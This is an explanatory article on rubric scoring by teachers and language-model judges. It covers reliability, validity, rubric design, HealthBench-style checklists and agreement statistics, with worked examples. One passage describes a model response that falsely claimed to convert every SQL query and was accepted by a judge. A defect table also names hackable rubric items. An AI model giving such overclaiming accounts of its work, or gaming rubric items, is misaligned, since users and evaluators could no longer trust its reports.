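# Rubric scoring by AI: validity, reliability and the risk of over-standardisation

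## Rubrics, reliability and validity: the basic ideas

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists the criteria for judging a piece of work, describes what better and worse work looks like on each, and explains how to turn those judgements into a score. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and presentations, and large testing programmes use them to keep scores consistent across many markers. Language models now do some of this marking, including of students' essays and exam answers. They also use rubrics to score the output of other language models, and those scores are used to rank competing systems or guide their training.

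In both uses, a score can look precise and still not mean what its readers think it means. This is an old problem in educational measurement, and the terms for discussing it predate language models. They are easiest to learn from a small example.

### An example rubric

A class writes short essays on whether the town should close its centre to cars. The teacher marks them with this rubric:

| Criterion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
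|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Takes no clear position | Takes a position but gives no relevant reasons | Supports a position with relevant reasons | Supports a position with relevant reasons and answers the main objection |
| Evidence | Gives no facts or examples | Gives facts or examples that do not bear on the reasons | Backs some reasons with relevant facts or examples | Backs every main reason with relevant, accurate facts or examples |
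| Language | Errors make much of the essay hard to understand | Frequent errors slow the reader down | Clear, with some errors | Clear and precise, with very few errors |

Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, list three essential features of a rubric: criteria, definitions of quality and a scoring strategy. Here each row is a criterion that covers one property of the essay. The text in each cell, called a level descriptor, describes work at that level of that criterion. The scoring strategy is to pick the best-fitting level in each row and add up the three numbers, which gives a total between 3 and 12. The rater is the person or system that assigns the scores.

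Real rubrics are messier. Reddy and Andrade reprint one for an annotated bibliography in an educational psychology course. It has five criteria of unequal weight, with 7 points for the annotations and 3 for the description of the research topic. Some of its descriptors mainly require counting (five journal papers, at most one of them from a website), while others require considerable judgement, such as deciding when an annotation is merely "token".

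The car essay rubric is analytic, because the rater scores each criterion separately. With a holistic rubric, the rater considers the criteria together and gives one overall score. For a holistic version, the teacher could write a single description for each of the four levels (level 4 might read "a convincing essay, well supported and clearly written"). Holistic scoring is quicker but loses detail. An essay scored 3, 3 and 3 and one scored 4, 1 and 4 both total 9, and only the separate scores show that the second writer needs help with evidence. HEQCO (2020), Ontario's advisory agency on higher education, therefore recommends analytic rubrics where the results concern individual students, and describes holistic ones as easier and cheaper for large assessments of whole populations.

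A checklist rubric takes the analytic approach further and consists of many yes-or-no items. The argument row might become "Does the essay take a position?", "Does it give at least two relevant reasons?" and "Does it answer an objection?". In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call such rubrics "atomic". The rater decides whether something is present, rather than how much of it there is. Checklists can require many criteria. For HealthBench, a benchmark (a standard test) of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, or a little under ten per dialogue.

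### Language models as raters

A judge model is a language model used as a rater. Judge models score student writing and exam answers, as well as AI outputs in benchmarks, especially on open-ended tasks with no answer key. Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, so the model being trained learns to produce whatever scores well.

A program sends the judge model a prompt containing the task, the work, all or part of the rubric, and instructions for formatting the answer. The model returns a level or a pass-or-fail verdict for each criterion, often with a short explanation, and ordinary code adds up the results.

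Everything an AI judge needs has to be in the prompt or in what the model learned in training. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), the judge had to reach each verdict from the rubric text and the response alone. The rubric's designers therefore split any criterion that joined several conditions with "and", because a response that met only one of them would have had no clear verdict. They also considered it a flaw for a rubric to rely on facts it didn't state. A judge model given only the words "relevant, accurate facts" can't draw on knowledge of the town and of last week's lesson, as a teacher could.

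### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which scores would be the same with another rater, on another occasion or in another run. Reddy and Andrade distinguish consistency between two raters (inter-rater reliability) from one rater's consistency over time (intra-rater reliability). For a judge model, running the same prompt again is the closest equivalent to a teacher re-marking an essay a month later. Reliability matters because if one teacher gives an essay 10 and a colleague gives it 6, the student's grade depends on who marks it.

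Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct, the ability or quality that the score should represent. For the car essays, the construct might be the ability to argue a case in writing. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. His account of validity also included the consequences of using the scores.

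A rubric that is sound in one setting can be misleading in another. Reddy and Andrade describe a rubric for literature reviews that one university wrote for master's students finishing their theses. A second university used it unchanged for students just starting theirs. The second university's raters consistently scored the same reviews higher than the first university's raters did, and the researchers attributed the gap to the mismatch between the rubric and the students.

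Reliable scores are not necessarily valid, as two essays marked with the example rubric show. Essay A, by a student still learning English, gives good reasons for closing the centre, supports each with figures from a neighbouring town and answers the shopkeepers' main objection, but its prose is full of mistakes. Essay B repeats its position in elegant sentences without giving a reason or a fact. Two tired raters both let the quality of the prose decide every row, so their scores agree but don't reflect the quality of the arguments. This is a case of the halo effect, in which one impression influences separate scores.

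| | Argument | Evidence | Language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A, following the descriptors | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Essay A, from both raters | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Essay B, following the descriptors | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Essay B, from both raters | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The raters agree on all six scores, so no measure of agreement between them would reveal that the marking puts the two essays in the wrong order.

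Raters who have a rubric can still mark something other than what it describes. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) recounts an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn in which people graded a piece of writing once with a rubric and once without. The mechanics of the writing, rather than its content, swayed the graders significantly even when they had the rubric.

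Adding more raters does not necessarily help. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) points out that a panel of judge models that all share a bias will agree closely on a useless signal. It proposes building test cases whose order is known in advance, by giving one language model five different sets of instructions, and then checking whether the rubric scores reproduce that order.

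Reddy and Andrade call reliability a necessary but insufficient condition of validity. If an essay's score depends heavily on who rates it, we can learn little about the essay from the score. But even highly reliable scores can have little validity. *Developing Valid and Reliable Rubrics for Writing Assessment*, a guide for university teachers, gives the extreme example of a multiple-choice test, which anyone can grade with perfect consistency but which is a poor guide to how well a student writes.

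### Messick's two threats and his question

Messick named two major threats to validity. One is construct under-representation, in which an assessment is too narrow and omits important parts of the construct. For instance, a student might argue that delivery vans cause most of the trouble in the town centre and that a ban on private cars would not address the main cause. This may be the best thinking in the class, but the example rubric has no row for originality, so the essay can score no higher than a competent one made of stock arguments.

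Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when an assessment is too broad, so that scores vary with something outside the construct. If raters give longer essays higher marks for evidence, whatever facts the essays contain, the evidence score partly measures length and favours students who write a lot. Construct-irrelevant variance can also lower scores. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with such heavy reading demands that poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants.

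Messick held that both threats are at work in every assessment. What counts as irrelevant is also open to argument. He observed that skill in communicating mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of some broader mathematical ability. The same problem arises with the language row. It belongs in the total if the school reads the total as a measure of writing, but if an admissions officer reads the same total as a measure of reasoning, a third of the available marks come from something else.

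Messick (1994), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, asked what evidence can assure anyone that rubrics "capture the fully functioning complex skill". Two decades later, Humphry and Heldsinger, who quote the question, found surprisingly little empirical research on it. Reddy and Andrade had earlier reviewed 20 studies of rubrics in higher education and found only four papers that discussed validity, three of them mainly about whether the wording and content suited the students.

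Expert judgement that the criteria cover the skill is initial evidence of validity. Humphry and Heldsinger adopt a more demanding standard from Borsboom and colleagues, who hold that a measurement is valid only if differences in the attribute cause differences in the score. That standard suggests an experiment in which researchers change only the quality in question and see whether the score changes.

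Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran a version of this test on seven judge models, which had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only style or format. Others changed the claim itself, for example from saying that a method "may improve" performance to saying that it does so substantially and consistently. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. With the cut-off between verdicts set so that the judges were at least 90% stable under harmless edits, they kept their verdict under 94.5% of those edits, which is very reliable, but changed it under only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The task was narrow and very different from essay marking, but the usual checks on judge models, which look for unwanted changes of verdict, would have passed these judges.

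### Standardisation and what it costs

Standardisation means fixing the criteria, levels and procedure so that all work is scored in the same way. Its main attraction is consistency. Humphry and Heldsinger cite Moskal and Leydens (2000), who argue in *Scoring Rubric Development* that formal criteria can reduce variation between raters.

Written criteria are rarely enough to make scoring consistent, because raters interpret vague wording differently (Jeong, 2015). Training also matters. In the pilot of a medical assessment that Reddy and Andrade describe, disagreement between raters accounted for 76% of the variance in patient-note scores. The figure fell to 12% after the organisers doubled the training time.

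Fixed criteria reduce differences between raters by limiting what they may take into account, but these limits can also exclude qualities that matter. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, say the risk lies in qualities that the rubric's author did not foresee, particularly those that experienced evaluators recognise but find hard to list.

Up to a point, reliability and validity may not conflict, since a clearer descriptor removes disagreement that had nothing to do with the essay. Over-standardisation begins when the score stops measuring part of the construct. In the example rubric, the top level for argument requires that the essay "answers the main objection", and raters will sometimes disagree about whether an answer is good enough. The teacher could end most of those disputes by changing the wording to "mentions an objection", but then a student who raises the shopkeepers'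 complaint and drops it would score as well as one who answers it.

Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks, in some cases by scoring them with a rubric and in others by picking the better of two. A language model had written the answers to each task at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' choices between pairs matched the intended order far better than their rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 (1 would be the exact order, 0 no relation to it), and took less than half the time. Language models used as judges showed the same pattern.

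Missing criteria may not explain all of that gap. People tend to be better at comparing two things than at scoring one, so the direct choices had an advantage whatever the rubrics contained. The gap is also smaller for single judgements, where the answer of higher intended quality came out ahead 66.9% of the time by direct choice and 54.2% by rubric. Still, 54.2% is not far above the 50% expected by chance, even though legal experts had written these rubrics and other legal experts had reviewed them.

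## How an analytic rubric is built

To build an analytic rubric, a teacher decides what the score should represent, chooses criteria, describes the levels of each, decides how closely to tie the rubric to one task, and sets weights. The teacher then tries the rubric on real work and usually revises it.

### Purpose and criteria

Moskal and Leydens advise teachers to write down the purpose and objectives of an assessment before writing any criteria, and then to compare the two lists. The comparison shows which objectives the rubric won't measure and which criteria match no objective and so probably don't belong. Their example is a mathematics question that asks pupils to explain which of two girls is right about how many numbers lie between 3.4 and 3.5. A teacher writing criteria for a good explanation can easily end up rewarding spelling and sentence structure, which adds construct-irrelevant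 variance to a mathematics score.

The task also has to fit the purpose, since no rubric can make up for a question that doesn't prompt students to show the skill. If the question about cars in the town centre doesn't ask students to consider the other side, a criterion about objections mostly rewards those who guessed what the teacher wanted.

Surface criteria, such as "Has three sources", are tempting because they are easy to check. Raters will rarely disagree about this one, but a student can meet it with three bad websites and miss it with two excellent reports. A substantive criterion, such as "Uses relevant, credible sources", describes the quality the teacher cares about but requires judgement. Surface criteria often just repeat the assignment instructions, so they measure whether students followed directions. That is sometimes appropriate, as when another program has to read a model's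 answer and the right format is therefore part of the substance.

### Level descriptors

The teacher next describes what work at each level looks like, preferably using real essays. One way is to sort old essays into piles of similar quality and write down what separates neighbouring piles. A description such as "answers the main objection" is more useful than "excellent argument" because it gives a rater something to look for instead of restating the verdict.

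Samples can also set the standard too low. If nobody in last year's class answered an objection, criteria drawn from the best pile won't include it. For *RubricBench*, a test set for rubrics used on AI outputs, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators write criteria from the instruction alone, so that no response could shape the standard. They then spot-checked the rubrics against responses. A teacher can combine the two approaches by taking the criteria from the assignment's purpose and the wording of the levels from the samples.

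*HEQCO's Guide to Developing Valid and Reliable Rubrics* (McKeown and Lenarcic Biss, 2018) says that rubrics usually have three to five levels. It also advises that each row assess only one thing, with nothing new added at higher levels. The argument row of the car essay rubric breaks this rule because it covers reasons up to level 3 and then adds objections at level 4. An essay that refutes the shopkeepers' case but gives no relevant reason of its own fits no level, and raters could defend either a 2 or a 4. A separate row for objections would solve the problem.

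Better wording has limits, though. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether AI answers met given criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed somewhat more over criteria with evaluative wording, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of the variation. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but also explained little of the variation. Reducing disagreement therefore depends partly on making the task clearer, not only the rubric.

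### Task-specific or generic

A generic rubric serves a whole family of tasks. The car essay rubric is generic because its descriptors never mention cars and would suit any argumentative essay. A task-specific rubric describes what a good answer to one particular question contains. Moskal and Leydens's rubric for the decimals question is task-specific because its top level requires the pupil to choose Nakisha and explain that there are more numbers between the two values.

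Such a rubric leaves less to interpretation, but the teacher has to write a new one for every question and can't show it to pupils beforehand without giving away the answer. It can also miss cases. A pupil who chooses Nakisha without explaining why fits none of its three levels. According to McKeown and Lenarcic Biss, generic rubrics tend to be less reliable if raters have too little training.

A task-specific rubric can also penalise good answers that differ from the one it was based on. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, a language model drafted a rubric for each case with access to the original doctor's reply. Physicians then pointed out missing criteria and wrong weights. The process also revised or removed criteria that fitted the doctor's reply too closely, because another clinically acceptable reply would have failed them.

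### Weights and the total

The usual way to combine the levels is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is the work's level on a criterion and w is that criterion's weight. Suppose the teacher gives argument a weight of 0.4, and evidence and language 0.3 each. An essay at levels 4, 3 and 2 then scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.1. Because the weights add up to 1, the total stays on the four-level scale.

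The rule assumes that all steps between neighbouring levels are equal, but the descriptors only put the levels in order. On argument, going from no position to a bare position adds 0.4, and so does going from relevant reasons to reasons plus an answer to the main objection. If the teacher thinks level 4 deserves a larger reward and counts it as 5, an essay at 4, 2 and 2 rises from 2.8 to 3.2. It then overtakes an essay at 3, 3 and 3, which stays at 3.0, although the raters' judgements have not changed.

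The rule also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. An essay that scores 1, 4 and 4, with no clear position but superb evidence and prose, gets a total of 2.8. An essay that scores 4, 2 and 2, with the best possible argument but weaker evidence and prose, gets the same total. That may be acceptable if the total is meant to measure writing in general, but hardly if it is meant to measure the ability to argue a case.

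McKeown and Lenarcic Biss suggest considering a minimum level for a pass, since raters might otherwise pass students who never attempted the exercise. In the example rubric, even a blank page would score 1 out of 4. They also warn against averaging across criteria, because each score applies only to its own criterion. This seems to conflict with a sample table in the same guide, which multiplies scores by weights that add up to 100%, producing a weighted average.

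A rubric's weights alone don't show which criteria produce the differences between total scores. For *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, a small study of Korean essays, Park and Han (2026) had three readers score six student essays and 24 by language models on 16 criteria, for up to 100 points. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more than the students'. Two criteria, spelling norms and a register suited to the genre, accounted for 8.19 of those points. On creativity and natural phrasing, the students' average matched or beat every model's. Six essays can't establish much about students in general, but in any weighted rubric, a criterion on which everybody scores alike has no effect on the ranking, however heavy its weight.

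### Trial and revision

For the trial, McKeown and Lenarcic Biss have several future users mark the same existing assignments, which should cover a range of achievement and as many criteria as possible. The markers meet to discuss large differences, students comment on the wording, and a larger group marks again. The developers repeat this cycle until the rubric needs no further changes, and then measure reliability. If the same people do the marking, they should have fresh samples.

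Moskal and Leydens recommend anchor papers, which are scored responses that show raters what each level looks like. They also observe that teachers sometimes discover, while marking, that they have criteria they never wrote down. Students who saw the rubric in advance shouldn't lose marks for not meeting these, so teachers have to save any new criterion for the next version.

*RubricCraft* (2026) applies the same idea to AI outputs, testing a rubric on varied attempts at a task. In its running example, three attempts put the right totals in a new spreadsheet column. One used live formulas and another pasted in fixed values that wouldn't update if the data changed, but the two tied because no criterion covered the difference. One criterion concerned changes to a second sheet but didn't specify whether restyling a header counted as a change, so the judge had to decide how to score the third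 attempt on it. These gaps became apparent only when someone compared the attempts. A trial can only expose flaws that its samples trigger, so without the pasted values, the missing criterion would have gone unnoticed.

### How checklist rubrics differ: HealthBench

Checklist rubrics for AI outputs usually attach points to each item. HealthBench, published in 2025 by Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, uses items written by physicians. It has a median of 11 items per conversation, according to the comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. Most items apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used these rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, reports 35,028 conversation-specific items and 6,152 consensus items in its sample. About 30% of the items described content to avoid.

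Each item carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for undesirable content. A judge model, GPT-4.1 in the original set-up, decides in a separate call whether the response meets each item. The program adds the points of all the items met and divides by the sum of the positive points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling:

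| Item | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with specific dosing | +8 | No | 0 |

The response's total of −3 points is divided by the 25 positive points available, giving a score of −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues clip each response's score to the range from 0 to 1, so this one becomes 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) instead allows negative scores for single conversations and averages all the scores with equal weight. With clipping, a dangerous answer can score the same as a useless one, and averages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

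One opening sentence telling the clinician to call for help would have raised the score from −0.12 to 0.68, because two items reward or penalise nearly the same thing. The overlap could be double counting or deliberate emphasis, and the points alone don't show which. *GAPS* (2025), which derives its own rubrics from medical guidelines, criticises HealthBench because people write and weight each item without a transparent reason for ranking one above another.

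Yes-or-no items avoid the problem of unequal steps between levels, but the points still let strengths offset weaknesses, apart from the penalties. *ClinConsensus* limits this by giving no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten of a case's 30 items. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, met 52.1% of the items on average but scored 32.9% under this threshold. Across all 11 models, responses met 60.2% of general items, such as disclaimers and good communication, but only 38.8% of items about the clinical content of the case. The threshold makes it harder to earn credit from generic items alone, but it also means that a single item can decide whether a response gets any credit.

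### Defects in rubrics for AI outputs

Researchers at the company Snorkel AI have catalogued what can be wrong with such rubrics. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, distinguish nine defects. In a checklist for the car essays, they might look like this:

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The essay is engaging" |
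| Ungrounded verification | "The traffic figures are correct", when the rater has no figures to check against |
| Non-atomic item | "Takes a position, gives two reasons and answers an objection", as one item |
| Missing criteria | No item about evidence |
| Misalignment | "Proposes a new bus timetable", which the task never asked for |
| Rigidity | "Cites the council's traffic survey", when other sources would do |
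| Redundancy | Separate points for "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" |
| Hackability | "Lists at least ten advantages", however irrelevant |
| Miscalibrated weighting | More points for the title than for the argument |

To test whether software could detect these defects, Aich and colleagues took 60 expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks and used a language model to add defects to them, one at a time. They then computed 17 measures of quality for every version. One measure was the share of a panel of five expert personas, all played by GPT-5.5, that rated each item essential.

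A simple classifier used the changes in the measures to identify which of eight defects, excluding weighting, a rubric had, and it was right 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, reading each rubric directly, was right 56.7% of the time and recognised undamaged rubrics as sound only 18% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier because it had information about the undamaged original, which someone checking a new rubric would not have. The researchers had also planted the defects themselves, so the 75.0% doesn't measure agreement with human annotators on defects that arise naturally.

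Merging several items into one made a rubric worse but raised one measure of its quality, the average relevance score, because each merged item related to more of the task. Automatically revising rubrics to raise that score would therefore produce compound items.

Weights need to be checked separately, because shifting points from essential to inessential items left 16 of the 17 measures unchanged. In the original rubrics, the experts' weights agreed only weakly with the panel's view of what was essential (an average rank correlation of 0.195), and the two were negatively correlated in 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison. Because GPT-5.5 simulated the panel, it is hard to know whether its judgments of importance were better than the experts'. Still, a response that failed only the lowest-weighted item the panel considered essential could, on average, keep 95% of the points.

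### Rubrics written by language models

Writing rubrics by hand is slow, so developers often ask a language model to do it. Small models make many basic mistakes. *C2* (2026) reports a blind check of 80 rubrics written by a model with 8 billion parameters: 21% missed a key requirement, 26% included something irrelevant, and 34% relied only on vague questions such as "Is it accurate?". Training the model to write better rubrics reduced these shares to 10%, 12.5% and 5%.

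A model might still apply its own criteria consistently. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for judging dialogue, assistants' answers, news summaries and biomedical summaries. Each model then used its own criteria to score the same texts twice, once with example scores in the prompt and once without. The two sets of scores agreed in 41% to 92% of cases, depending on the model and the task. GPT-4o reached 85% on assistants' answers and 86% on dialogue, but 59% on news summaries.

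Siro and colleagues also had the other models apply criteria written by GPT-4o or Llama. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none. On dialogue, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria and from 0.40 to 0.78 for GPT-4o's. On biomedical summaries, it stayed below 0.2 for every criterion, even general ones such as coherence. Chen and colleagues conclude from this work in their survey that generating a rubric once and using it with all models is a mistake. The results support this conclusion much more for specialised material than for dialogue.

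Human-written criteria did not solve the whole problem, however. When the models applied them, their scores correlated with human scores at about 0.8 on dialogue but at no more than 0.30 on biomedical summaries. The models may have lacked the knowledge to judge those summaries.

Newer models also have trouble choosing criteria. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, 1,147 pairs of responses and asked which was better. They picked hard pairs, such as ones where the worse response was longer or better formatted. The models chose correctly 47% to 60% of the time with their own rubrics, where guessing would give 50%, and 73% to 85% of the time with human-written ones. Generating more rubrics or refining them repeatedly didn't close the gap. All seven models still did better with their own rubrics than without any, by between 1.6 and 19 percentage points, although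 Chen and colleagues warn that a poor rubric can be worse than none.

Rubrics from five automatic methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and most of their items matched no human criterion. An unmatched item isn't necessarily bad, but omitting some of the human criteria reversed the verdict. One user asked for code that would convert every possible SQL query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The human rubric required the response to say that covering all cases was unrealistic and to define what it would support. The model's rubric required a complete converter and particular programming tools, so the judge rejected the honest partial solution and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle everything.

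## How consistency between raters is measured

Once a rubric is ready, its developers usually want to know whether different raters give the same work the same score. Reliability also depends on whether a rater gives the same essay the same score twice, and whether a student's scores are consistent across tasks.

Moskal and Leydens mention tiredness, mood and knowing who wrote the work as reasons a human rater may score the same work differently on different occasions. A rater who knows the students may read a correct answer from a failing student more critically than an identical one from a strong student. A judge model doesn't get tired, and if it always picks the most probable next word, it will usually return the same score for the same prompt. This consistency is weak evidence that the scores are right, because a program that gave every essay a 2 would also be perfectly consistent.

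Consistency across tasks depends on the student as well as the rater. A student who knows the town centre well may write a convincing essay about cars there but a poor one about school uniforms. Even if ten raters gave the essay about cars identical scores, those scores could be a poor guide to the student's score on the other essay.

### Two raters and 100 essays

Suppose a teacher and a judge model each score the same 100 essays on levels 1 to 3, without seeing each other's scores:

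| | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Machine: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 1 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Human: 2 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Human: 3 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays that get identical scores from both raters. These essays lie on the diagonal, and they total 20 + 40 + 20 = 80, or 80%. Adjacent agreement is the share whose two scores differ by at most one level, which here is 100%. A short scale inflates this figure. Two raters who picked levels at random would land within one level of each other 78% of the time on a three-level scale, compared with 28% on a ten-level scale.

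Some exact agreement also happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. Both raters give level 1 to 25% of the essays, level 2 to 50% and level 3 to 25%. If their scores were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.375 of the essays. Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.425 / 0.625 = 0.68

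A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Kappa counts a disagreement between 1 and 3 the same as one between 1 and 2. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares the distance, so an essay whose two scores are one level apart gets a penalty of 1, and one whose scores are two levels apart gets a penalty of 4. The table has 20 essays with scores one level apart and none further, for a total penalty of 20. Multiplying each row total by each column total and dividing by 100 gives the number of essays expected in each cell by chance. That puts 50 essays one level apart and 12.5 two levels apart, for an expected penalty of 50 × 1 + 12.5 × 4 = 100.

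QWK = 1 − 20/100 = 0.80

Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The usual version, Pearson's, divides the covariance of the scores by the product of their standard deviations. Here each rater's scores average 2 and have a variance of 0.5, and the covariance is 0.4, so the correlation is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80. The correlation equals QWK here because the two raters' scores have the same average and the same variance.

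The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the essays rather than from differences between raters or random error. It can be used with more than two raters. One version ignores a constant gap between raters, and another counts the gap as error. Both are about 0.80 for this table, since neither rater is stricter overall.

### Lenient raters and the limits of QWK

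If the scale also had a level 4 and a different judge model scored every essay exactly one level higher than the teacher, the correlation would be 1, although the two would never agree. Chance agreement would be 25%, so kappa would be (0 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = −0.33. If students needed a 3 to pass, the teacher would pass 25 of them and this model would pass 75.

Reddy and Andrade report a suggestion that correlation-type measures may be adequate when the result is a total score for a grade, while feedback on individual criteria may require agreement. The example shows why a total with a pass mark needs agreement too. A constant gap is the easiest fault to correct, because subtracting one level from every score would make this model match the teacher exactly. A low kappa alone doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from a constant gap.

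QWK counts leniency as error but penalises it only lightly. The lenient model gets a QWK of 0.50 without a single matching score. QWK can also give the same value to very different patterns of error, or different values to the same number of errors. Two more cases use the original three levels. In the first, the model matches the teacher on 95 essays but puts the other five at the opposite end of the scale from the teacher's score. In the second, teacher and model each give 90 essays a 2, five a 1 and five a 3, but they choose different essays for the 1s and 3s.

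| | Exact agreement | Kappa | QWK | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 80% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model one level too lenient | 0% | −0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Five errors of two levels | 95% | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Most essays at level 2 | 80% | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Five errors of two levels count as much as 20 errors of one level, so the first and third rows have the same QWK. Whether those errors are equally bad depends on how the school uses the scores. If a 3 leads to a scholarship, giving a 3 to five of the weakest writers may be worse than making 20 errors of one level.

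In the last row, a QWK of 0 is fair in one sense, since the model can't pick out the essays that the teacher considers unusually strong or weak. Yet this model makes as many one-level errors as the original. A class of similar students can therefore produce a much lower QWK than a mixed class, so a single minimum value, like those testing programmes set for machine scoring, can represent different levels of accuracy in different classes. QWK also treats the steps between levels as equal. It treats the two raters symmetrically too, so the model's QWK falls even when the model is right and the teacher is wrong.

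### Separating the sources of variation

Two statistical approaches go further and divide the variation in scores among writer, task, rater and criterion. Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation comes from each source and from combinations of them, such as when a rater is strict only about evidence. A school can use these estimates to work out whether a second rater or a second essay would do more to make the scores reliable. Many-facet Rasch models place every writer, task, rater and criterion on a common scale. In a typical version, the log-odds that an essay gets level k rather than the level below equal the writer's ability minus the task's difficulty, the rater's severity, the criterion's difficulty and the difficulty of the step up to level k. The lenient model would get a low severity estimate, and the ability estimates for the students it scored would be adjusted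 for its leniency.

These methods can show that raters are not the main problem. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter applied generalizability theory to tasks, occasions, raters and methods of measurement. They found that people could learn to judge complex performances consistently, and that the choice of tasks was the bigger problem. Where tasks matter that much, adding a third rater to a single essay does little to make the assessment more reliable.

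In the patient-note assessment where longer training cut the variance due to raters to 12%, scores were more reliable for ranking candidates than for placing them at the right level. The researchers analysed 61,497 ratings of 6,225 candidates. Reddy and Andrade report a coefficient of 0.71 for candidates' relative standing and 0.65 for their absolute scores, which they describe as moderate reliability. The scores were still far from perfectly reproducible, even though raters contributed far less to the variation.

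### What human raters achieve with rubrics

In *The use of scoring rubrics* (2007), Jonsson and Svingby reviewed studies from 1995 to 2006 at all levels of education. In that review, exact agreement between raters was mostly between 55% and 75% (18 studies), and adjacent agreement was close to 90% (14 studies), as reported in *¿Qué sabemos sobre el uso de rúbricas en la evaluación de asignaturas* (Marin-Garcia and Santandreu-Mascarell, 2015), which compares three reviews of rubric research.

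These ranges are hard to interpret because, as Marin-Garcia and Santandreu-Mascarell point out, the review didn't report how many levels each rubric had. On a four-level scale like the car essay rubric's, random scoring would give 62.5% adjacent agreement. They also caution that the usual labels for kappa values, such as "good" for 0.61 or more, apply only to two-way judgements like pass or fail.

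Jonsson and Svingby concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, topic-specific and accompanied by exemplars, rater training or both. Exemplars are scored samples, like the anchor papers that Moskal and Leydens recommend. In training, raters usually score the same few samples separately and then discuss where their scores differ, much as they do when trying out a new rubric.

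The studies in Reddy and Andrade's review of higher education vary widely:

| Study | Who scored what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Forgette-Giroux (2001) | A professor and the students themselves, on about 100 portfolios | 75% average agreement |
| Dunbar and colleagues (2006) | Two of the researchers, on 100 student speeches | ICC of 0.96 for the whole scale, 0.82 to 0.97 for single criteria |
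| Oakleaf (2006) | 25 raters in groups of five, on 75 pieces of work on information literacy | Kappa of 0.41 |

The researchers who scored the speeches presumably shared an understanding of the rubric that 25 raters in separate groups would find harder to reach. The results also use different measures, with different minimums for acceptable reliability. Reddy and Andrade give 70% agreement as the typical minimum, but for Oakleaf's study they mention a minimum kappa of 0.70. The worked table has 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.68, so it would meet only the first minimum.

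In a study at Lund University in Sweden, *Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement of Rubrics for Assessment of Scientific Writing*, Ekvall Hansson, Svensson and colleagues (2014) had three well-informed teachers score 37 master's theses by medical students. The rubric had ten items, each scored from 1 to 4. The ICC for the total score was 0.76, and on average the teachers agreed on 90% of the pass-or-fail decisions.

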